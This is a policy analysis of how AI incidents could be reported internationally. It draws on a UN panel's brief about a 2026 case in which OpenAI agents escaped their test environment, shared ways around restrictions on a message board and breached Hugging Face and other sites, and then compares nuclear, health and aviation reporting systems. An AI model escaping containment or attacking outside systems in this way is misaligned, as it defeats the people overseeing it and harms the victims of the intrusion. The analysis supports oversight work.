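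The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen, and it is right not to, because one incident is not enough to establish a probability. Some experts think human extinction is plausible and others dismiss it, and the Panel found no reliable estimate of the odds. The Panel is not reassured by that uncertainty, or by the fact that OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped this particular episode.

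The Panel observes that a failure can spread from one company or country to another, and that no single firm or government sees enough cases to spot every new pattern. This is the main argument for pooling reports. The Panel makes no recommendations, including on who should pool them, but it reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage risk through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but that these methods "may not be enough" as agents become harder to monitor.

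### How much of the brief came from OpenAI?

The Panel depended almost entirely on what OpenAI chose to disclose about events inside the company. Even METR's review relied on records that OpenAI supplied. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also stresses that METR had said its review would be short and would answer a specific set of questions, without a full search for root causes. The brief's counts of agents and messages, which Global Issues reports, match those from the METR and Redwood review.

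The immediate lesson, about neglected cybersecurity, has the weakest independent support. The METR and Redwood review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the Panel had to judge them from OpenAI's account and the agents' escape. Its judgment is very likely correct, but the Panel could not go beyond what OpenAI had revealed about which safeguard failed first or who at the company knew about it.

Other parts of the brief are better supported. Hugging Face had published its own account of the intrusion, so the Panel had a second source for what happened on the victim's side. The broader claims about how training produces misaligned goals also draw on earlier research, so they would still hold if OpenAI had got some details wrong.

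In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), AI policy researchers Tucker, Dignum and Ericson question why the Panel picked this incident first, and why it presents a failure of security and corporate oversight as a problem with AI agents. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They think existing liability for corporate misconduct is reason enough to act. The Panel discusses liability, but warns of difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover.

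The 
criticism that the Panel let OpenAI off is only partly fair. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, which spreads responsibility beyond the company, and the Panel's discussion of agents with goals of their own fits that description. But the Panel's default interpretation is that basic security was neglected, which is less flattering to OpenAI.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel reads the agents' messages as if human-like minds had written them. For example, the brief describes agents that "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They are right that a transcript alone doesn't prove what an agent intended. But investigators can use the messages without settling whether agents have intentions. The agents used the board to share ways around the restrictions, and a message that passes on a working exploit is evidence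 of how the exploit spread.

The disagreement affects what an incident report should contain. People who blame the model will want transcripts and details of its training, while those who blame the company will want to know who approved the test, what staff had noticed by May and what they did about it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a good deal of evidence about the model but kept evidence about its own conduct largely outside their review, and the Panel had no way to ask for that evidence.

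The Panel probably chose this case because it had by far the fullest public record. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A panel confined to published material will study the incidents that become public in these ways. The Panel's brief discussed OpenAI's agents but could not mention that the company's agents had targeted UNCTAD's website for three months, because that news came out five days later.

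### Why incident counts mislead

A detailed case study can show that something is possible. But the Panel would need counts to say whether AI incidents are becoming more common or where they are worst, and the existing counts are poor.

The OECD's monitor, one of the two databases that the Panel cites, draws on news stories and uses AI to write its summaries. It has at least four entries on the OpenAI affair:

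- OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, lists breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, a cloud computing company, and then adds that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to square with the breaches.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August, covers the message board and the attacks.
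- OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), dated 19 August, attributes the hack to "an AI agent" and reports a two-week halt in development and testing.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September, refers to thousands of agents and combines Hugging Face with a separate incident, in which agents posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site.

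A count of entries would give four incidents, which differs from the number of victims. The total would also depend on how many newspapers kept covering OpenAI.

Duplicates are fairly easy to remove. Missing incidents are a harder problem, because the number that people observe is the true number multiplied by the chance that an incident gets reported:

observed incidents = true incidents × chance of being reported

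In a hypothetical example, Country A has an incident-reporting law and an active technology press. Country B has neither, but its people use AI agents ten times as much.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents in a year | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of being reported | 50% | 5% |
| Observed incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Hours of agent use | 100 million | 1 billion |
| True incidents per million hours | 2 | 1 |
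| Observed incidents per million hours | 1 | 0.05 |

Country A has twice as many observed incidents as B, but B actually has five times as many incidents as A. B's agents are still safer per hour of use, with half as many incidents. Dividing observed incidents by hours of use, the *denominator*, ranks the countries correctly but exaggerates the gap, making A look twenty times as dangerous as B when it is only twice as dangerous. This is because the denominator corrects for the difference in hours of use but not for the difference in the share of incidents observed.

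Changes in the reporting rate also distort trends. Suppose A tightens its law, which raises the chance of a report to 90%, and its companies improve their safeguards, which cuts true incidents to 150. Observed incidents would rise from 100 to 135, and a minister could easily conclude that the law had failed.

Something similar may have happened after the Hugging Face breach. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists disclosures from two other AI labs among the responses to the breach. A chart of public incidents would show a jump that summer, partly because companies checked their records and decided to disclose what they found.

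Language also affects how likely an incident is to be reported. The Panel's July report describes machine translation into Tigrinya that turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticide. Tigrinya is spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A mistake like that in a rural clinic could do serious harm without appearing in a newspaper that the OECD's software scans. The Panel acknowledges that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. Low incident counts elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that AI is safe there.

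### What data would fix this

First, each incident needs a single identifier, so that four news stories about it are not counted as four incidents. Reports should also give the date, the system involved, who first noticed the problem, and which reporting rules applied at the time. Recording these rules lets analysts tell whether a change in the data reflects a change in the law or in the incidents themselves.

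Calculating incident rates also requires denominators, either hours of agent activity or numbers of completed tasks, by country and type of system. Developers have these figures for the models they run themselves, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that they share no common standard for analysing usage while protecting users' privacy. Developers cannot see how people use open models on their own machines, though surveys could give rough figures.

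Someone then has to estimate the chance that an incident is reported. One way is to compare two separately compiled lists. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year, victims report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers' list includes half of the incidents that victims reported. If it also includes half of all incidents, the true total is about 120, of which the two lists together contain 80. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by tagging a catch and counting how many tagged fish are in the next one.

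The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other, but with AI it often does. A victim may learn of a breach only because the developer told them, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Incidents that neither side noticed lower it further. A better check would be for auditors to search a random sample of a developer's logs for incidents and see how many the company had reported, but they would need access to the logs.

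Counts alone would not explain why incidents happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding incidents involving agents, and that analysts need structured information such as users' prompts. A press story about Medicare might establish that an agent got into a portal, but an analyst would need the agent's instructions and a log of its actions to learn whether it misunderstood an instruction, followed a malicious one or worked around a block on its own.

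The Panel could ask for much of this under its present mandate. It could publish a standard list of fields, invite developers to supply usage totals, and print the reporting rules beside every national figure it cites. Developers that already publish incident reports might well cooperate, but those with the most unreported incidents would have the least reason to, and the missing data would bias the Panel's figures in the same direction as before.

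## How does the IAEA handle reports of nuclear incidents?

The IAEA runs or helps to run five systems for nuclear incidents, which governments set up at different times for different purposes. Its inspectors work in a separate system, the safeguards against diverting nuclear material to weapons, and do not investigate accidents. People tend to picture these inspectors when they propose "an IAEA for AI".

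| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | How fast | Who sees it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | The state responsible for the plant or activity | A radioactive release that may endanger another state | "Forthwith" | Affected states, the IAEA, then other governments | Yes |
| Emergency website (USIE) | Government contact points | Any nuclear or radiological emergency, and lesser incidents | At any hour | Officials with accounts | Only when a treaty requires the message |
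| Severity scale (INES) | A national officer | An event worth explaining to the public | Days to months | Anyone | No |
| Operating experience system (IRS) | A national coordinator | A fault at a plant with lessons for other plants | Usually months | Regulators and plant operators with accounts | No |
| Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) | A national point of contact | Theft, loss, smuggling or discovery of radioactive material | Target of 24 hours, rarely met | Participating states, and in part international organisations | No |
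| Safeguards | The state, with inspectors checking | Routine changes in the stock of nuclear material | Fixed schedule | IAEA safeguards staff | Yes |

Of the five incident systems, only one is binding, and it covers the fewest events. Governments have bound themselves to warn one another of accidents that may spread across a border, but they share almost all other incident information voluntarily.

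### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff first looked for a leak there. Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the radioactivity was coming from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. With an earlier warning, governments downwind could have told farmers to keep cows indoors and parents not to give their children fresh milk.

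Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) in Vienna on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident, along with a companion treaty on emergency assistance. The IAEA traces both treaties to the accident. The Convention took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

The duty to notify falls on the state with jurisdiction over the plant or activity, even if a private company runs it. It applies when all of these are true:

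- the accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel factory, a shipment of waste or a satellite's nuclear power source;
- radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape;
- the release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The border condition makes the duty narrow. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, little radioactivity escaped, so a similar accident today might not qualify, although every other operator would want to know about it. The Convention also sets no threshold for how much radiation could matter, so the state that had the accident judges its own case. States may choose to report lesser accidents. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they would also report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the mandatory list leaves out.

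The state first sends the IAEA and the countries at risk a short notice of what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever it knows about the facility, the "assumed or established" cause, the likely course of the accident, the material released, the weather, radiation readings and the steps it is taking to protect people outside the plant. It adds more information as the emergency develops. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Each government and the IAEA must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

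This design works well for warnings because nobody has to be certain before sending one. Enforcement is weak, however. The Convention sets no deadline in hours, imposes no penalty, and gives the IAEA no right to inspect. Governments that disagree about its meaning must first consult for up to a year. Either may then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of that procedure when it joined.

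A 2017 case exposed a weakness in the rules for reporting nuclear accidents. Monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russian authorities denied that there had been an accident at any of their plants, and no state has accepted responsibility. Even if the ruthenium was Russia's, it could have argued that it did not have to notify anyone, because the amounts reaching other countries were too small to endanger health.

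The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the convention, four of which are international organisations. The total was 134 at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Only 31 of the 132 states that are parties have a working nuclear power plant, so about three-quarters would mainly receive warnings. A treaty on AI incidents would probably attract a similar membership, with many states that could be affected and few that develop AI. The nuclear treaty is valuable because the states with the most reactors also joined, including the United States, China, France and Russia.

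### The emergency website

Governments send urgent messages through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website. The IAEA launched it in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima accident, to replace two older systems, according to World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications*. An official submits a standard online form, which alerts the IAEA's emergency centre. Other users receive an alert when the report is posted. Officials can also use the site to ask for help, such as teams to measure radiation.

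More than 1,400 people from over 150 states and 19 international organisations have accounts on USIE, the IAEA's emergency communication site, according to the agency's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. What they can read depends on their role. The site carries messages about sabotage and theft as well as accidents, so a government can report an event before it knows whether it was deliberate. That would suit AI incidents, where the cause is often unclear for weeks.

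Governments sent the IAEA information on only 35 events in the year to June 2025, according to the agency's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Releases that endanger another country are very rare, so most of these reports were probably voluntary. The reporting site also carried more than 220 posts on the situation in Ukraine, where IAEA staff are stationed at nuclear plants in a war zone.

Over the same period, the IAEA and its members used a practice version of the site for more than 28 exercises, nearly as many as there were real events. The largest ran for 36 hours and simulated a severe emergency at Romania's Cernavodă plant. The drills exist because people seldom use the emergency channel, and between uses officials change jobs, passwords expire and people forget which form to fill in. An AI body with a few dozen urgent notices a year would have the same problem.

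### Fukushima's changing severity rating

The IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help officials explain events to the public. It runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. National authorities rate an event by its harm to people and the environment, any loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and any failure of the safety layers meant to prevent an accident.

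A national officer shares the rating through USIE, and it appears on a public website, according to the IAEA's *Notification and reporting*. Officers submitted 22 ratings in the year to June 2025. The IAEA hosts the website but does not approve the ratings, and national authorities are responsible for what they post.

In 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator had to rate the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant while it was still going on, without knowing the state of the reactors. An earthquake and tsunami had cut the plant's power on 11 March. Most of the gauges in the control rooms went dark, and workers took batteries out of cars to get readings from a few of them.

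| Date in 2011 | Provisional rating | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 4 | Release of radioactivity from reactor 1 |
| 18 March | 5 | Damage to reactor cores |
| 12 April | 7 | Estimates of the total release from the whole site |

Fukushima's rating rose to level 7 in April because scientists had worked backwards from measurements to estimate the total radioactivity released, most of which had escaped in March. The public could easily have concluded that the plant was getting worse. Two Japanese government bodies estimated the total at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Both figures were far above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands, so the gap between them did not affect the rating. Level 7 is the highest level, so Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl, which had released about ten times as much.

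In mid-March 2011, the French nuclear regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 6, while Japan's official rating was still 4. The IAEA had no power to replace Japan's rating with its own, so the public heard different ratings from the two governments.

Warnings should not depend on grades, so Japan did not need to wait before telling anyone. Under the Convention, a state reports facts as they come in and does not have to rate the accident at all. It would make sense to separate warnings from grades for AI incidents too. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which other services they had used. Any grade officials gave the incident that week would have rested on a small part of the evidence, but they could still have sent a useful warning with the grade left blank or marked as provisional.

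How quickly a state reports an incident also depends on whether the report would embarrass it. The IAEA's public list, *Events*, had 24 entries in November 2026, and seven of the ten newest had a rating. For those seven, the gap between the event and the public report ranged from three days, after a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico, to more than nine months, after a British worker inhaled radioactive material. The median was eight weeks. Some of that time was spent discovering the event and some analysing it. The other three entries came from Iran, whose regulator reported military strikes near the Bushehr nuclear plant and at industrial sites that use radioactive sources. It posted each report on the day it heard of the attack, without a rating, and named Israel and the United States as the attackers. A state that sees itself as the victim has a strong reason to report at once, and it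 may use the report to make an accusation. An AI body that accepted reports from affected states would receive some reports like these, and would have to decide whether to publish the accusations along with the facts.

### Pooling faults and thefts

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the IAEA and the NEA have run together since the early 1980s, is meant to keep nuclear plants from repeating each other's mistakes. After a plant analyses an event, a national coordinator writes a report describing the sequence of failures, the root causes and the repairs. Other regulators and operators can then check whether their own plants use the same valve, for example, or have the same gap in training. Reporting is voluntary and the reports are not public, which makes it easier for the people involved to be frank.

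The closest equivalent for AI would be a technical report on how agents got out of a test environment, which other developers could use to check their own test environments. AI developers need such reports at least as much as nuclear operators do, since many companies train their models in similar ways. But they have a stronger reason to withhold information, because they sell to the same customers everywhere and a candid report could help a rival or frighten a buyer. Electricity companies on different continents seldom compete, so one loses little by telling another about a faulty pump.

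The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) covers radioactive material that is no longer under the authorities' control. The IAEA set it up in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. It includes theft, loss, illegal sale and dumping, as well as failed attempts and scams in which someone offers harmless material as uranium, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use.

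States that join the database do not have to report incidents. Those that do report aim to do so within 24 hours, but the IAEA concedes that this is "rarely accomplished". The database is therefore unsuitable for raising an alarm, and under the guidelines, urgent cases go to USIE. The two systems are separate enough that the IAEA (2022) held a webinar for its members about reporting to each.

An ITDB report has two parts. Part 1 records the date, place and type of incident, the material involved, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 is a narrative account of the incident. Participating states normally receive both parts, but the reporting state can withhold Part 2, for example during a police investigation. International organisations receive only Part 1, and the public sees only totals. Governments outside the scheme may send reports but cannot read anyone else's, which gives them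 a reason to join.

States participating in the IAEA's incident database did not agree on a definition of "trafficking" until 2015, twenty years after it opened. They now classify each incident by whether a link with trafficking or malicious use is likely, unlikely or impossible to determine. States reported 147 incidents in 2024, and such a link was likely in 3, unlikely in 123 and undetermined in 21 (IAEA, 2025). An AI database would also need an undetermined group, for incidents where nobody has supplied the agent's logs.

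Coverage is poor. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, according to NucNet. The other 111 may have had nothing to report, or their officials may not have heard about incidents that did occur. The IAEA warns that police forces sometimes tell only the courts about a case, so the national point of contact never learns of it. The 2025 total was 61% higher than the year before, an increase the IAEA attributed to states reporting old incidents late.

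### What safeguards inspectors do

Safeguards begin with a state's own accounts of its nuclear material, which inspectors then check by counting, weighing and measuring. The basic calculation is similar to a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If inspectors measure 109.8, then 0.2 kilograms is unaccounted for. That might be measurement error, and it is far below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But a shortfall of that size every month would be alarming, because someone could be removing the plutonium a little at a time.

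Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show if anyone has opened a container. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors made more than eighty field verifications for every event that governments reported through USIE in a year, and most of those verifications were routine.

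Safeguards inspections can reveal that plutonium has gone missing, but they can't determine why a cooling pump failed. IAEA experts went to Japan in May 2011 to study the Fukushima accident, but they did so by agreement with the Japanese government, without an inspector's right of entry. Even in a special inspection, which the IAEA can request when a state's declarations leave doubts, inspectors look for nuclear material, not the cause of an accident.

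The IAEA's incident reporting and safeguards work overlap in places. A state that loses nuclear material must tell the safeguards department, even if it also files a voluntary report with the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). The department receives ITDB reports too. But the IAEA's leadership treats safety and safeguards as distinct subjects. In a statement to the agency's board, the Director General described a drone strike in May that left the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates in need of diesel backup power. He presented it as a threat to nuclear safety and listed the conflict's damage to safeguards as a separate concern (IAEA, 2026).

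### How much of this would work for AI?

Material accounting would not work for AI models. It can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the stock. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that run AI systems, and might use the count to look for undeclared computing power. But they would learn nothing from it about an incident such as the Medicare breach, because all the chips were where they should have been.

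Other countries can detect a nuclear accident for themselves. Sweden found out about Chernobyl without help from Moscow, and 54 states now share radiation readings through the IAEA. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* also provides for the agency to study a monitoring system for a non-nuclear state whose nuclear neighbour has not joined the convention. A government that hides a large release can therefore expect others to find out, which gives it a good reason to report first. AI developers face less of this pressure because the victim of an intrusion may not notice it or be able to trace it, as the Medicare and Hugging Face cases showed. An AI notification treaty would depend much more on the reporting company's honesty, unless someone outside the company could also look at its logs.

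An AI treaty would need to rewrite the Convention's border test. Radioactive material drifts with the wind, so forecasters can work out which countries to warn. A popular AI service has users in most countries from the day it launches, so almost any serious fault in it "may" cross a border. The treaty would therefore have to rely on severity to limit the number of notices. The border test would still suit intrusions, where a system run from one country enters a computer in another.

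Licensing also helps nuclear regulators get reports, because a regulator knows who operates every reactor in the country and can make prompt reporting a condition of the licence. A government could do something similar for frontier AI while a small number of companies build the models and run them on their own servers, by listing those companies and giving each a contact point. This stops working once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because thousands of people may then run it without a licence that a regulator could take away.

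At the top levels of INES, officials can convert a mixture of radioactive substances into one figure. AI harms have no such common unit, and any formula that added stolen passwords to deaths would be arbitrary. But INES officials can also rate an event by how many safety layers failed, even if nobody was hurt. In May 2026, Spain rated an event at its Cofrentes plant level 2 because valves on the main steam lines had been out of action for longer than the rules allow. Regulators could grade AI near misses similarly. An agent that gets past one barrier but not the next would rate lower than one that leaves its test environment, crosses the company's network and reaches the internet. On this scale, OpenAI's escapes in May and June 2026 would have scored well above zero before the agents did any damage at Hugging Face.

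The rest of the IAEA's reporting system would work for almost any hazard: round-the-clock contact points, a standard form, a first notice that can be incomplete, regular updates, drills and a two-part report. Most of these are cheap, and a group of governments could start using them without a treaty or inspectors.

The ITDB also partly answers the objection that AI is too scattered for nuclear-style reporting. Reactors are few and fixed, but radioactive sources are spread across hospitals, factories and courier vans, and thieves sometimes take one without knowing what it is. Governments have still pooled reports on these sources for three decades. However, fewer than a quarter of the ITDB's members filed a report in 2025. Because this is the part of the nuclear system that most resembles AI, an AI body that relied on governments to volunteer reports should expect to receive none from most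 of them in a typical year.

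## How do health and aviation bodies get states to report and investigate?

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), both UN agencies, rely on binding rules that set out in advance what each government must do and by when. Under the WHO's rules, governments must report dangerous outbreaks, and the WHO can ask a government about an outbreak it hasn't reported. Under ICAO's rules, a government must investigate an air accident on its territory and let certain other governments take part. Neither agency can send investigators into a country without its consent.

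### How a state reports an outbreak

The International Health Regulations cover 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic showed that a short list of named diseases did not help against a new one. Changes to the Regulations bind every state that does not object by a deadline.

A report reaches the WHO in five steps:

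1. Local health workers notice more illness or death than they would expect and tell their superiors.
2. National officials assess any urgent event within 48 hours.
3. They use a short questionnaire, the *decision instrument*, to decide whether the WHO needs to know.
4. If it does, the country's national focal point notifies the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
5. The government keeps sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of what it is doing about the outbreak.

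The focal point must answer at any hour. It also gathers information from hospitals, ports and other ministries, so that the WHO has a single contact in each country. It may still need permission to report. In Britain, the focal point asks the health department for approval before it notifies the WHO of a disease on the mandatory list, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

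Four diseases are on that list, and officials must report even a single case: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events that might matter abroad, they answer four questions, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024):

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
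- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government must report an event if it answers yes to any two of the four questions. Suppose doctors in a city with a busy airport find a dozen patients with a pneumonia they cannot identify. The unknown cause makes the event unusual and the airport makes spread likely, so the government must report it even if nobody has died. Not knowing the cause therefore counts in favour of reporting, which is appropriate for an early warning system. Under the guidance, a country that needs outside help to control the event should answer yes to the first question, on whether the public health impact is serious. One whose officials are getting calls from foreign journalists should answer yes to the fourth, on the risk of travel or trade restrictions.

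The International Health Regulations give national officials 48 hours to assess a report once it reaches them, then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. The weakness is that neither deadline covers delays at the local level. A local official can withhold a report for two weeks without the national government missing either deadline.

### When a government says nothing

The WHO can use news stories, doctors' posts or a tip from another country without waiting for the government concerned to report, but it must ask that government for confirmation before acting on them. The government then has 24 hours to reply and share whatever information it has. The International Health Regulations call this "verification", but the state confirms the facts itself, which is far weaker than a nuclear inspector's measurement.

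The WHO also offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows, after taking the government's views into account.

Reports from other countries provide a further check. A state that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours, even if the country of origin has not acknowledged a problem.

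Governments get some control over their reports in return for being open. The WHO can't make a notification generally available to other states until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease has crossed a border, or found either that the country cannot contain it or that the movement of people and goods requires immediate controls. These limits cover what governments send in but not what the WHO learns from the press, so a government that stays silent has less protection than one that reports.

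The latest amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025, changed "may" to "should" in the provisions on the WHO sharing information about an uncooperative state and on a state consulting the WHO about an event it does not yet understand well enough to assess. They also name clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause among the events that officials must assess using the four questions, and create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments do not give the WHO a right of entry.

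The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, citing its sovereignty, and Italy also rejected them. The US then left the WHO in January 2026. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change that shortened the period for objections, so they had until March 2026 to decide, and the amendments took effect in September 2026 for any of them that did not object. Binding states unless they object produces very wide membership, but it could not keep the United States, the leading AI developer, from leaving.

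### What went wrong with COVID-19

The WHO first heard of COVID-19 through unofficial channels rather than a notification from China's focal point. On 30 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. The WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes: health officials in Taiwan wrote to ask about the coverage, a disease-tracking website carried a machine translation of it, and the WHO's office in China spotted a public bulletin from Wuhan.

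The WHO formally asked China for more information on 1 January 2020 and for verification on 3 January, when it received details of 44 cases. It alerted every government on 5 January, so the part of the system that turns a rumour into a warning took five days. These dates come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that the WHO's member states had requested.

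Later steps were slower. The first WHO mission reached Wuhan on 20 January, a week after Thailand found an infected traveller from the city. Chinese experts publicly confirmed that same day that the virus was passing between people, although there had been signs of this by the end of December. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an international emergency. The Director-General declared one only on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

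The reviewers concluded that the International Health Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". They thought the WHO could have told governments to assume from the start that the virus spread between people. They criticised the governments just as strongly, because most did little until March even after the WHO issued its highest alert. The reviewers called February 2020 "a lost month". Faster notification would have helped less than it seems, because so many governments chose to wait and see.

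They also found that health officials at every level "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak. South Africa's experience the following year supports this finding. The country told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a flight ban the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon followed. South Africa had looked hardest for new variants and reported promptly, but it lost much of its summer tourist trade.

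The reviewers wanted the WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice, with standing visas so that its experts could travel at once. Governments gave the WHO none of these powers in the 2024 amendments, and the reviewers' call for incentives to report early is also largely unanswered.

### Who investigates an air accident

Aviation has gone further with investigation. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives each state a role according to its connection with the flight. The table applies these rules to a disputed case, the destruction of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in January 2020.

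| Connection with the flight | State in this case | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Accident happened there (*state of occurrence*) | Iran | Leads the investigation |
| Registered or operated the aircraft | Ukraine | May appoint an accredited representative |
| Designed or built the aircraft | United States | May appoint an accredited representative |
| Lost citizens | Canada and others | May send an expert, with fewer rights |

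An accredited representative can take part in every aspect of the inquiry, suggest lines of questioning and see all the relevant data, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2020) explained when it sought that status. The manufacturer's home state can take part because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft and can fix a fault in every other aircraft of the same model.

The state where the event occurred must promptly notify the other states involved, and also ICAO if the aircraft is large enough. If that state is unaware of a serious incident, the state where the aircraft is registered or its operator is based must tell it. A near-collision on a runway can therefore lead to an inquiry even if nobody was hurt.

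*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists the deadlines for accident investigations. After an accident that attracts public attention, investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days. They later send a draft of the final report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 on request. Investigators must attach any comments they do not accept. The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the investigating state must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

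Annex 13 also lets another entitled state ask in writing to conduct the investigation if the state of occurrence neither conducts nor delegates it. If the requesting state gets no reply within 30 days, it should investigate with the information it has. A participating state may also publish safety concerns if neither the final report nor the progress statements appear.

States, not ICAO, investigate aviation accidents. ICAO normally stays out unless the responsible state asks for help, and even then it usually acts as an observer or explains the rules, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Its main job comes afterwards, when the investigating state sends it a record in standard categories, such as aircraft model, phase of flight and type of event. ICAO can then compare accidents from different countries.

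### Why the inquiry leaves out blame

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Police, courts and insurers run their own inquiries. An engineer who fitted the wrong bolt is more likely to admit it to someone trying to prevent a repeat than to someone who might prosecute.

Encouraging people to admit mistakes only works if their admissions don't end up in court. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical details and draft reports outside the investigation. A designated authority in the investigating state, often a court, can still release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to the current investigation and future ones. The factual findings go into a public report, so victims' families learn what happened even if they never hear the recording.

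### Flight PS752

Iran's military shot down Flight PS752 a few minutes after take-off on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board, 138 of whom had ties to Canada. Iranian officials denied responsibility at first and admitted it within days. Because the aircraft came down in Iran, an Iranian board led the inquiry into what Iran's own armed forces had done. Ralph Goodale, a former Canadian minister, wrote in the Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* (2020) that "the perpetrator ends up in charge of the investigation."

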